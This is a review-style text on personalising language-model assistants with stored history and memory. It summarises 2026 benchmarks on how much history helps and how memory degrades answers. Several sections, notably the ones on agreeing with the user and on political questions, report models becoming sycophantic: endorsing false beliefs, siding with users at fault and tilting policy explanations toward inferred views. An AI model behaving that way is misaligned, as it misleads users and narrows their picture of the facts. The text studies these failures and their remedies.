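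## How much history adds, and where the gain stops

The PRISM participants had about six conversations each, too few to show reliably what any one of them rewarded. An assistant with memory may have hundreds to draw on. A longer record should give a better picture of the user, although in the earlier calculation each extra pair of records added less than the pair before. Recent experiments have looked for the point where the gain levels off, and some found that beyond a certain point more history made the results worse. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because a system can store a long history but give the model only a little of it.

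### Vague requests and clear ones

History would be most valuable if it could make up for what a request leaves out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *APeB* by varying both the clarity of the request and the amount of history, using records from a video platform where people also shop. Each of the 5,648 cases follows one heavy user from a first search to a purchase within 30 minutes. Before buying, the user searched at least twice and viewed at least nine other products in the same category as the one they bought. Each case also includes up to 60 days of the user's earlier activity, on average 187 interactions with products and videos, including 18 orders.

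The study uses two searches from each session. The intent query is the earliest search that fits the eventual purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). The refined query is the last search before the purchase that names a type of product or its features, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The model receives one of these queries, a list of products and either some of the user's history or none, and ranks the five products the user is most likely to have bought. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which it ranks the purchased product first.

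The other products on the list are "hard candidates", which the user viewed in the same session but didn't buy. The lists average 14 products, so guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. With a vague query and 60 records of history, GPT-5.2 scored 25.6%. When the researchers replaced the hard candidates with random products, it scored 95.9%, because few of the random products fitted the search. A test with random alternatives therefore mostly measures whether a model understands the words of the request.

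The table shows Hit@1 for two language models and for UniSAR, a recommender system that the researchers trained on users' past searches and purchases.

| Model and query | No history | 6 records | 60 records | Gain from 60 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, intent | 23.8% | 24.7% | 25.6% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-5.2, refined | 33.4% | 35.2% | 37.4% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B, intent | 21.2% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.5 points |
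| Qwen3-235B, refined | 30.4% | 33.1% | 35.8% | 5.4 points |
| UniSAR, intent | 14.1% | – | 25.9% | 11.8 points |
| UniSAR, refined | 18.3% | – | 29.2% | 10.9 points |

For GPT-5.2, refining the query added 9.6 points without history and 11.8 with it. History added much less, 1.8 points with the original query and 4.0 with the refined one. It therefore added 2.2 points more when the query was clear, and for Qwen3-235B this difference was 3.9 points. If history mainly filled the gaps in vague requests, it would have added less to clear ones.

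This is the reverse of the gene-editing example, where history added nothing to a well-written request. History probably helps more with a refined shopping query because the query still fits many of the products on the list and makes clearer which records matter. Past purchases of loose cotton tops are good evidence about what someone searching for "oversized long-sleeve" wants. "Campus ootd" could refer to tops, shoes or bags, so it is harder to tell which purchases are relevant.

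A better first message would probably gain less than the 9.6 points. Users had been browsing before they typed the refined query, and some may already have seen the product they went on to buy. They may have learned from the products what they wanted and what to call it, so a clarifying question at the start might not have got this information from them either.

The results for UniSAR suggest that the histories contained information that the language models missed. Without history, UniSAR was much worse than GPT-5.2, but 60 records brought it level on vague queries. Some of that gain may come from information that GPT-5.2 already infers from the query's wording. However, a small comparison with people also suggests that the models missed something. Over 100 sessions, people picked the right product 34% of the time from vague queries and 40% from refined ones, compared with 25% and 38% for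 GPT-5.2. People were better mainly on vague queries, although a difference of nine sessions is imprecise.

GPT-5.2 used the history better when the choice was simpler. In another test, it chose between the purchased product and one alternative at a time. It was right 70.8% of the time with no history, 68.1% with a different user's history of the same length, and 83.1% with the user's own. The gain therefore depended on the history being the user's own, and at 12.3 points it was much larger than the 1.8 points in the main test. The model seems able to apply a user's taste when comparing two products, but seems to do so less well when picking one from 14.

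Attempts to get more out of the history had modest results. Increasing it from 60 records to 240 slightly lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Replacing the raw records with a list of preferences GPT-5.2 had extracted from them raised Hit@1 by one or two points for two weaker models but made no difference for GPT-5.2 itself. Having GPT-4.1 use the history to rewrite the vague query before another model ranked the products raised scores by an average of 1.7 points across eight models. Letting GPT-5.2 look up more details about the products and the history added less than a point with vague queries but about six with refined ones. The newer GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.2 on both kinds of query.

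There is also a limit to what any history could reveal here, because purchases depend on stock, promotions and which products the platform shows first. Even people with the refined query failed to identify most of the purchases.

### How many records to show

The APeB results suggest that the gain has levelled off by 60 records. On other tasks it stops much sooner. *Less Is Personal* reports tests of Qwen3.5-9B on six LaMP tasks, such as tagging films or writing headlines as a particular user would. For each request, the model received a fixed number of the user's records, starting with those most similar to the request.

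| Records shown | Extra tokens | Quality index | Cases worse than with no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.15 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 97.56 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 560 | 98.45 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 918 | 98.71 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1,755 | 97.93 | 31.7% |

The quality index combines the scores on all six tasks. The first record provided more than half of the total improvement, and the fourth and fifth together added only about a tenth. Up to five records, the results resemble the earlier calculation, which assumed every record was equally good. But here each new record is less similar to the request than those before it, and the index was lower with ten records than with three.

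Adding history made some outputs worse, even when it raised average quality. About one output in eight was worse with one record than with no history, and almost a quarter were worse with five records, the number that gave the highest average quality. The researchers caution that five is not the best number for every task. They also tested nothing between five and ten, so quality could peak somewhere in that range.

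Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, also found that the best number of retrieved records depends on the task. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B one, two or four records, its errors in predicting product ratings were smallest with two, while it tagged films best with four.

### A rule for stopping

If the right number of records varies, a system could decide it afresh for each request. This is what ENOUGH, the method that *Less Is Personal* proposes, is meant to do. A search first finds up to 20 of the user's records that resemble the request. A small model called the controller then builds a selection from them, starting with nothing. At each step it can add one of the remaining records or stop. It estimates the value of each option as follows:

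value = task gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.1 × length

The task gain is how much the selected records raise the probability of the user's actual answer. Specificity is how much more the user's own records help than similar records from other people. Length is the number of tokens the records add to the prompt. The researchers put all three on comparable scales before combining them.

The controller takes the option with the highest value, and stops if there is a tie. If it stops before adding anything, the model answers without history. The value of adding a record includes the benefit of whatever the controller might add next, so it can choose a record that helps only in combination with another. Boutilier's approach to questions looks ahead in the same way.

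In real use nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the controller has to predict these values. It learns this from past cases where the researchers knew the user's answer and could test many combinations of records.

ENOUGH did better than eight other ways of selecting or using records on all six tasks. It added about 510 tokens on average and made 15.0% of cases worse than with no history, compared with 918 tokens and 23.2% for a fixed five records. To check the stopping decisions, the researchers forced the controller to continue past the point where it would have stopped. One more record improved the overall value in 18.0% of cases and lowered the quality of the output in 16.9%. Three more records improved the overall value in 9.9% and lowered the quality in 35.9%. In the remaining cases, the extra records made no difference or brought a gain too small to justify them.

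The method stopped too early in 8.8% of cases and too late in 10.7%, compared with the best choices the researchers found by searching.

These results are about how much history the model reads. Results also varied with how much history was stored. For users with the shortest histories, ENOUGH selected no records for 26.6% of requests, compared with 8.3% for those with the longest. For users with long histories, it used more than twice as many tokens, and the quality of its results was slightly higher (99.6 against 98.9). A larger store presumably gave it a better chance of finding something useful. There were also more chances for error, as the share of cases made worse rose from 13.7% to 18.0%.

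### How much of the gain is personal

As the LaMP email results suggested, a record can help by showing the model what a good answer looks like, as well as by revealing something about the user.

To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced users' records with other people's records, matched on subject, length and similarity to the request. They then measured how much the records raised the average log probability of the tokens in the user's real answer.

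| Records shown | Gain in log probability per token |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole selection | 0.005 |

A gain of 0.041 makes each token about 4.2% more probable, and a gain of 0.024 makes it about 2.4% more probable. Almost 60% of the gain therefore remained when the records came from someone else. Most of what remained depended on the subject, because another user's whole selection kept only about an eighth of the gain.

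The remaining 40% or so depends on whose records they are. This figure may underestimate how much taste matters, because people who write about the same subjects may also share some habits. Also, only 87.5% of the records had suitable matches. Still, an experiment that compares a user's history with no history at all will overstate the gain from personalisation, because a few good examples from anyone would have produced part of that gain.

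In the shopping test, by contrast, another user's history did not help GPT-5.2 at all. But the researchers matched the substitute history only for length, so it would rarely have concerned the kind of product the user was looking for. The model also had to choose from a list, so it did not need examples of how to write an answer.

### One relevant conversation among many

The history in LaMP is easy for a model to use because every record is an earlier instance of the same task. A chatbot's history is more mixed. For example, someone who asks for a workout routine may have mentioned their age only once, in a conversation about something else.

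*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,936 requests like this. The right answer depends on something about the user, such as their age group, country, religion, health, field of work or preferred style of communication. No earlier conversation states it outright, but the model can infer it from one conversation or, in some cases, several together. For example, a teenager might mention other people "in my grade". The researchers mixed these conversations with others that revealed nothing about the user, and tested Qwen3.5-27B on histories of increasing length. Another copy of the model judged whether each answer suited the user, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

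The last column of the table shows how much of the benefit of the relevant conversations remained as the history grew.

| What the model read | Average tokens | Accuracy | Share of the benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant conversations | 502 | 74.4% | 100% |
| 5 conversations | 1,021 | 60.3% | 50% |
| 10 conversations | 1,972 | 54.2% | 29% |
| 30 conversations | 5,744 | 50.8% | 17% |
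| 50 conversations | 9,325 | 49.0% | 10% |
| 200 conversations | 36,530 | 47.5% | 5% |
| No history | – | 46.1% | 0% |

The benefit had halved by the time the history reached five conversations, and with 200 the model did hardly better than with no history. The model made little use of the evidence in those conversations, even though they fit within its context window of about 262,000 tokens.

The score without history is high because a cautious, general answer often suits the user. Qwen's answers to health questions were acceptable 75% of the time without any information about the user. For questions that depended on the user's country, the figure was 11%, and adding the relevant conversation raised it to 83%.

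When the researchers stated the missing fact, accuracy rose to 95.4%. That one line about the user helped more than the conversation that implied the fact, and far more than 200 conversations that included that one. This is another reason to put facts such as age or a medical condition in a standing instruction.

Qwen's results may be worse than those of the best current assistants. The researchers turned off its reasoning mode, and the other models they tested were also small or inexpensive. With 50 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash kept 38% of the benefit, GPT-5.4-mini 17% and Claude Haiku 4.5 8%.

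The test is also harder than ordinary use. The researchers chose conversations that revealed the fact but were the least similar to the request, then filled the rest of the history with the irrelevant conversations most similar to the request. A real teenager would probably reveal their age many times over a year, and few of their other conversations would resemble the request so closely.

This design was deliberate, because most systems search a history by similarity. In histories of 200 conversations, a standard search put a relevant conversation among its top ten results for 34% of requests, and for fewer than 1% of the 895 hardest. Asking a language model to rank the conversations did not solve the problem. On the hard requests, GPT-5.4-mini received 30 conversations, including the relevant one, and placed it in the top ten 8% of the time. Choosing ten at random would have included it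 a third of the time. Qwen placed it there 13% of the time. When the instructions explained that a useful conversation might be on an unrelated topic, Qwen's rate rose to 35%, little better than chance.

### Weighting the whole history

Cao and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a system does best when it uses everything. Their method, TAP-PER, never puts the records into the prompt as text. It represents each record as a vector and calculates a weighted average of all of them. The weight of record j is proportional to:

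exp(s_j) × (1 + t_j)^−a × (1 + n_j)^−b

Here s_j is a score for how relevant the record is to the current request, t_j is the time since the record, and n_j is how many places back the record is in the history. Training sets the scoring method and the numbers a and b, which control how quickly old records lose influence. The weights add up to 1.

The system converts the average into eight vectors and adds them to eight others that it has learned for that user. The eight sums go in front of the prompt, much like the user embedding in P-DPO. The model therefore receives eight vectors of personal information whether the user has 50 records or 1,000.

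The researchers tried shortening the history first, keeping only the 10, 20, 30 or 50 records that shared the most important words with the request. On both tasks they tested, tagging films and writing titles for academic papers, every shortened version did worse than the full history. They conclude that the learned weights can reduce the influence of irrelevant records while keeping useful ones that a word search would discard.

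This is weaker evidence for long histories than it first appears. The film users had only 56 records each on average, so a limit of 50 can't have removed much from a typical user's history. The title task had longer histories, averaging 443 records, but only 107 test questions. The comparison also changes both the length of the history and how its records are selected, so a shorter history chosen by a better method than word search might have done as well as the full one.

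A separate test varied the length of the history, using people whose records were not used to train the personalised system. Accuracy in tagging films stayed between 62.6% and 62.9% however many records the system could use. For titles, the overlap between the generated title and the user's real one rose from 0.504 with the shortest histories to 0.540 as more records became available. Even a system that can use a long history therefore gains from it only on some tasks.

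Training on the individual user made a larger difference. Without personalisation, the model tagged 59.5% of films correctly, and retrieving four records raised this only to 59.8%. The weighted history brought it to 65.7%, and adding the vectors learned for each user brought it to 75.1%. Some of this gain came from further training of the shared model, and the users were among the most active in the dataset. The method also gives newer records more weight, and without this, accuracy on films fell from 75.1% to 71.4%.

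### Why the results differ

The formula for TAP-PER's weights helps explain why more history is harmless in one experiment and damaging in another. Suppose, for illustration, that one record is relevant to a request and scores 5 points higher than every other record. Ignoring the effect of time, its weight is e^5, or about 148, times that of each other record. It receives 94% of the total weight among 10 records, 60% among 100 and only 13% among 1,000. To keep 60% among 1,000 records, it would have to score 7.3 points higher than the rest.

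If half the records are relevant, together they receive more than 99% of the weight, however long the history is. The weight on relevant records therefore depends on their proportion and on how clearly the system can tell them from the rest. Language models use a similar weighting internally when they read a long prompt, so the same arithmetic applies to them, at least roughly.

A history of film tags is close to the second case, because most of a user's earlier tags help predict how they will tag the next film. The workout request is close to the first, because only one of the 200 conversations is useful. The shopping histories fall in between. A user's past orders repeatedly show their taste, but the model can't identify the relevant ones without information about what the user is shopping for.

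The method of selection matters most when relevant records are rare. Selecting by similarity works well if those records resemble the request, and most benchmarks are built so that they do. Okite and colleagues measured how often the relevant conversation was more similar to the request than a random one from the same history. This was true for 98.7% of requests in PrefEval, compared with 51.2% in their own benchmark and 22.1% of its hardest requests. A memory system that relies on similarity could therefore do very well on PrefEval and still miss a relevant record that doesn't resemble the request, such as the only mention of a user's age.

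How much a longer history helps also depends on what information is missing. A single record can establish a fact such as the user's age, but evidence of the user's taste in titles or clothes is usually spread over many records, so a longer history helps more with taste.

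## When remembered information makes answers worse

A memory system can find the right record and show it to the model, yet still make the answer worse. Almost a quarter of the LaMP outputs deteriorated when the model read five of the user's records, but those scores do not show what went wrong. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this more closely and together cover four failures.

The simplest failure is using a memory that is irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. Cross-domain leakage happens when a memory from one area of life affects an answer about another. For example, a user who once mentioned failing biology at school might ask for the side effects of a blood-pressure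 drug and get a simplified list that opens with a reference to her exam, when she wanted the full list.

Preferences also go out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Finally, memory can cause sycophancy. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cardiologist who prefers treatment A for a patient whose results favour treatment B. Her profession is a good reason to make the explanation more technical, but not to recommend A.

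A remedy for one failure may not fix another. For example, sorting memories by area of life could keep the biology exam out of the question about medicine, but it would not separate a taste for rhythmic music from a request for sleep audio, because both belong under music.

### Irrelevant memories

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, measured how much memory causes models to over-personalise their answers. They used language models to write 1,700 questions for 20 users, and two people checked each question. The users' histories came from LoCoMo, an existing set of long conversations. Some questions have nothing to do with the history, as when a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others are bait that resembles the user's interests but isn't about them. The rest test for sycophancy and repetition (whether answers to related questions are all alike).

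The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100. Higher scores mean less over-personalisation. MemU and MemOS are more elaborate memory systems that also summarise or link records. The overall score weights irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy equally.

| Questions | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the history | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
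| Bait | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| Sycophancy about facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Overall | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 |

Across six models, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The comparison favours models without memory, because a model with no information about the user's cooking can't bring it up. The repetition score also falls whenever answers become more alike, even if they are alike because the user always wants figures. Half of the sycophancy questions mention things the user never said, so they test whether the model accepts false memories rather than whether it misuses accurate ones. Without those questions, GPT-4o-mini's drop with MemU would be 47% instead of 51%.

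To find out why memory had this effect, Hu and colleagues measured attention, the internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each token as it writes. After adjusting for length, retrieved memories received on average more than twice as much attention as the user's question. High attention is consistent with the scores, but it does not prove that a memory changed the answer. The memory systems also contributed by returning many records even when none resembled the question. A stricter similarity threshold would remove those records, but it would not help with the bait questions, for which MemU retrieved memories with an average similarity of about 80% to the question.

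Feng and colleagues tested how well models judge how much a preference should affect an answer. In their benchmark, RPEval, a model reads a preference and a request, then chooses to ignore the preference, consider it alongside more general suggestions, or obey it. Annotators checked the correct choice by hand for each of the 953 test cases. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly.

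| | Should ignore | Should consider | Should obey | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 beat chance (one in three) at recognising preferences to ignore, and only slightly, even though the prompt told every model to check whether the preference applied. When a request came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while no model did so in more than 6%.

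The researchers argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures only partly support this, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. They also looked at how errors arise as a model writes its answer. When a user asked for a present for a cat, an unrelated preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the suggestions shifted towards a party.

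### Leakage between areas of life

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including several newer ones. Each of its 500 cases gives the model a request and between 4 and 16 memories. In 200 cases, some memories come from other areas of the user's life and should not affect the answer. Another 200 test sycophancy. The remaining 100 are controls, in which a good answer needs at least one of the memories. Without the controls, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every memory.

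Another language model judged the answers. A leakage or sycophancy case counted as a failure if any of its three answers failed. Each control case had one answer and counted as a failure if that answer left out any relevant memory.

| Model | Leakage failures | Sycophancy failures | Control failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
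| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o also failed more than half of the controls, so it may have leaked little partly because it made little use of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and failed almost none of the controls. Across the 18 models, leakage and control failures were only weakly negatively correlated (−0.38), so a model can avoid leaking irrelevant memories and still use the useful ones.

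Ordinary users would see these failures less often than in these tests, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any of three answers failed, so a model whose answers failed independently 22% of the time would fail 53% of cases. But the memories do cause the leakage, because swapping them between cases cut the failure rate by a factor of 2 to 12.

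The worst combination was memories about education affecting answers about health, at 61%. Models also tended to apply the user's traits to other people the user asked about, which is the risk in the earlier example of choosing a retirement present for a colleague.

### Preferences that have changed

An outdated preference is harder to filter out because it was accurate when the system stored it and concerns the right subject. A search for reading preferences will find both a user's old taste for non-fiction and their new one for novels.

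Uddin and colleagues built a benchmark called Memora to test this. They simulated ten users over a week, a month and a quarter. In the longest version, each user had about 2,000 conversations and made an average of 1,171 changes to what the system should remember, of which 18% were updates and 19% deletions. Most memory tests check only whether the right information appears in the answer. Memora also deducts marks for outdated information:

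score = max[0, P − λ(1 − F)]

P is the share of the required current details that the answer includes, and F is the share of the outdated details that it avoids. The weight λ is the share of all the checked details that are outdated. Suppose a question checks three current details and one outdated one, and the answer includes all four. An ordinary test would give the answer full marks, but Memora gives it 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

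The researchers tested six memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. The average deduction for outdated information, summed over three tasks with a combined maximum of 300 points, grew from 18.2 points after a week to 29.5 after a quarter. For models that read the conversations directly, it shrank from 32.6 to 17.8. The longer histories did not fit in these models' context windows, so they lost current information along with the old, and the smaller deduction was not an improvement.

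One system, MemoBase, scored 68.9 out of 100 for recommendations after a week and 45.6 after a quarter. Of 25 faulty recommendations from the best-performing memory system, the researchers traced 16 to outdated preferences and 7 to incomplete retrieval. Old preferences therefore harm recommendations more as a memory store grows, unless the system removes them.

### Agreeing with the user

A system can accurately record a false belief. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose school taught that people can see the Great Wall of China from space. The user later asks whether this is true, without mentioning school. When the researchers put memories like this before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

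Even accurate memories can make answers worse. Ning and colleagues selected cases from three benchmarks in which every memory was accurate and relevant, and found that adding the memories reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Whenever a correct answer became wrong, the new answer followed the memory. The test was probably small, since the scores on the separate benchmarks were all multiples of 4%.

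These experiments used invented users, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 students at American colleges. The students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without each student's history.

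The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. In all ten, readers had blamed the person asking. The researchers rewrote the dilemmas so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

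The models received either the student's conversations or a profile that a model had extracted from them. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
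| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their larger effect. Unrelated conversations from another dataset also raised sycophancy in three models, by 5 to 15 points, so information about the user may not be necessary for the effect. A model's accuracy in describing a student's personality made no detectable difference to how often it sided with that student.

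Political questions gave a different result. The students rated how closely explanations of possible government policies matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference on average, but when it could infer a student's views, its answers moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Such an answer may contain nothing false, but it gives the user a narrower picture of the options.

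Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of information about the user from the effect of having any personal conversation in the prompt. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 simulated users, each inviting the model to agree with a claim, and tested 14 models with 13 combinations of profile and conversation. They counted a failure only when the claim needed correction and the model did not challenge it.

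| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then the user's own conversation | +3.53 |

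Someone else's profile had little effect, so the harm came from details that fitted the user's message. Personal conversation had a separate, smaller effect, even when it was another person's. Length does not explain either result, because the equally long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. The profile did the most harm when it came directly before the message, and less when a 32,000-token conversation separated them.

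The user's profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average effect is much smaller than the largest effects Jain and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and messages, and a dilemma with no settled answer may leave more room for siding with the user than a plainly false claim. Both used difficult cases, so neither measures how often memory leads to bad advice in ordinary use.

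Profiles may do more harm than conversations partly because they omit context. If a user states a misconception and the assistant corrects it, the conversation contains the correction, but a list of extracted memories may contain only the misconception. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems produced more sycophancy than the raw conversations, and that extraction caused much of the increase. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the history instead of extracting separate memories, reduced the sycophancy.

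### How well the remedies work

Defenders of interaction history can reply that the harm comes from how systems select and use memories, not from storing them. A person who knows about the failed biology exam would not mention it. On this view, better filtering, forgetting and training should reduce the harm and keep the benefit.

Filtering is the easiest remedy to test, because PersistBench measures the harm and the benefit together. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to test a milder alternative, which keeps all memories but groups them under headings such as health, finance and family. The table shows average failure rates before and after each remedy. The starting rates differ because the studies used different sets of models.

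| Remedy | Leakage | Sycophancy | Control failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 60% (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 0% | 88% to 14% | 20% to 97% |
| Similarity threshold of 50% (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% to 24% | – | 23% to 71% |
| A language model selects the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 31% | Almost unchanged | 19% to 27% |
| Memories grouped by area of life (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% to 47% | 97% to about 95% | 23% to 21% |

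The strictest threshold works only because it comes close to turning memory off. Using a language model to select memories keeps much more of the useful information, and grouping keeps all of it but removes only about a sixth of the leakage. Grouping also works best when each memory clearly belongs to one area, and a real user may have hundreds of memories to sort.

Prompting the model to check its memories involves a similar trade-off. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of reviewing or condensing memories after retrieval. The most effective raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but lowered scores on LoCoMo's questions about the user's past by up to 8.5%. Methods that did not harm recall improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. No combination came close to the score of the same model without memory.

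Feng and colleagues had more success with a method that considers how the user phrased the request. For each possible way of using the preferences, the model predicts what the user would have written if they had meant that, and compares it with the real message. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime, for example, would probably have said so. The method also ranks the possible uses by how plausible they are for this user, and chooses the one with the best combined ranking.

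In RPEval cases with several preferences, this method handled all of them correctly only 24.0% of the time, though the next best prompt managed just 6.7%. On failures from a commercial assistant, the method raised the figure from 48.2% to 73.4%, whereas a plain reminder to check relevance lowered it to 12.6%. The method neglected useful preferences slightly more often.

Forgetting helps a system handle preferences that change over time. According to *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a system that keeps a summary up to date can remove a preference that no longer holds, while retrieval by similarity has no way to rank it lower. TEPA's results with reversed preferences also support withdrawing old entries. But even a current preference may not apply in every context. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a memory system that keeps notes in files followed changes in preferences better than retrieval did, yet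 still applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

Sycophancy is the hardest of these failures to blame on poor selection of memories. A filter that removes irrelevant memories will keep the cardiologist's profession, because the assistant needs it to choose the right level of detail. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, too, the harmful profile was the one that matched the user. Even when the selected memories are relevant, the model must still determine which parts of the answer they should affect.

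Some newer methods attempt this. Ning and colleagues' system works out what a memory could justify in other requests where it might come up, then writes an instruction for the present request. That instruction might let the cardiologist's profession influence vocabulary but not the choice of treatment. Sharma, Dlugosz and Zhou (2026) tested a simpler gate in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* that keeps, rewrites or drops each memory. In their tests, the gate preserved substantially more accuracy than removing all the memories.

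The differences between models suggest that training can also help. Claude Opus 4.5 combined fairly low leakage with good use of memory, and GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic when given the students' histories. Neither comparison shows what in training made the difference. Users' preferences are one possible training signal, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) predicted which answers people preferred, with or without their memories, 72.8% of the time.

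The defenders' reply is strongest for leakage, where at least one model does well on both measures, and for outdated preferences, where systems can delete or replace old entries. For sycophancy, it is still mostly unproven. Even GPT-5.2, which had the lowest sycophancy failure rate of the 18 models in PersistBench, failed 59% of the cases. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect the problem by also generating an answer without the user's history. If only the answer that uses the history sides with the user, the history is probably the reason.

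## Whether people prefer the personalised answers

Memory benchmarks mostly score answers against criteria that researchers chose in advance, such as whether an irrelevant preference affected the answer. These scores may not match which answers users prefer. Three experiments from 2026 therefore had people judge or use systems personalised to them.

### Answers with and without memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trains a reward model on the choices of 87 people to predict whether people will prefer an answer that uses their memories. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce an editable list of facts about them and a list of their recent requests. They then added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers retrieved nine of these memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with them and one without. Participants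 saw the two unlabelled answers side by side and said which they would rather receive. After excluding unreliable participants and incomplete pairs, the researchers had 821 judgements.

The instructions for using the memories also varied. The ordinary prompt told the model to use memories where relevant. The conservative prompt allowed only those that would meaningfully improve the answer, and the aggressive prompt told the model to look for connections to the user's life wherever it could.

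| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative prompt | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary prompt | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive prompt | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

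If each prompt accounted for about a third of the judgements, chance could easily produce the 3-point gaps for the conservative and ordinary prompts. The 15-point gap for the aggressive prompt is less likely to be chance, so prompting a model to personalise more seems to make its answers less popular.

The differences between models were larger. With the same instructions, memory made answers more popular for Claude and GPT-5.2 but much less popular for Gemini. The near-tie under the ordinary prompt is an average of opposite results, so it is weak evidence of how memory would affect any one assistant.

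Two examples suggest when memory helps. In the first, a participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The memories included a plan to watch the Tom Holland Spider-Man films, so the answer with memory recommended one film a night. The answer without memory gave general advice and asked what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memory.

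Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory suggested noon, which the memories listed as the participant's most productive time. The answer without memory suggested late morning or early afternoon, and its plan also covered that evening and the next morning. The participant thought the answer without memory was much better. Memory identified the films, which the request hadn't named, but it added little to the advice about the presentation. That difference may explain the two preferences, though neither participant gave a reason.

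In the 291 pairs where participants thought one answer was much better, they tended to choose the answer with memory when it was longer and had more headings, so some of the preference for or against memory was about presentation. They were also more likely to choose the answer with memory when the memories were relevant to the request, and less likely when it made unwarranted assumptions about them.

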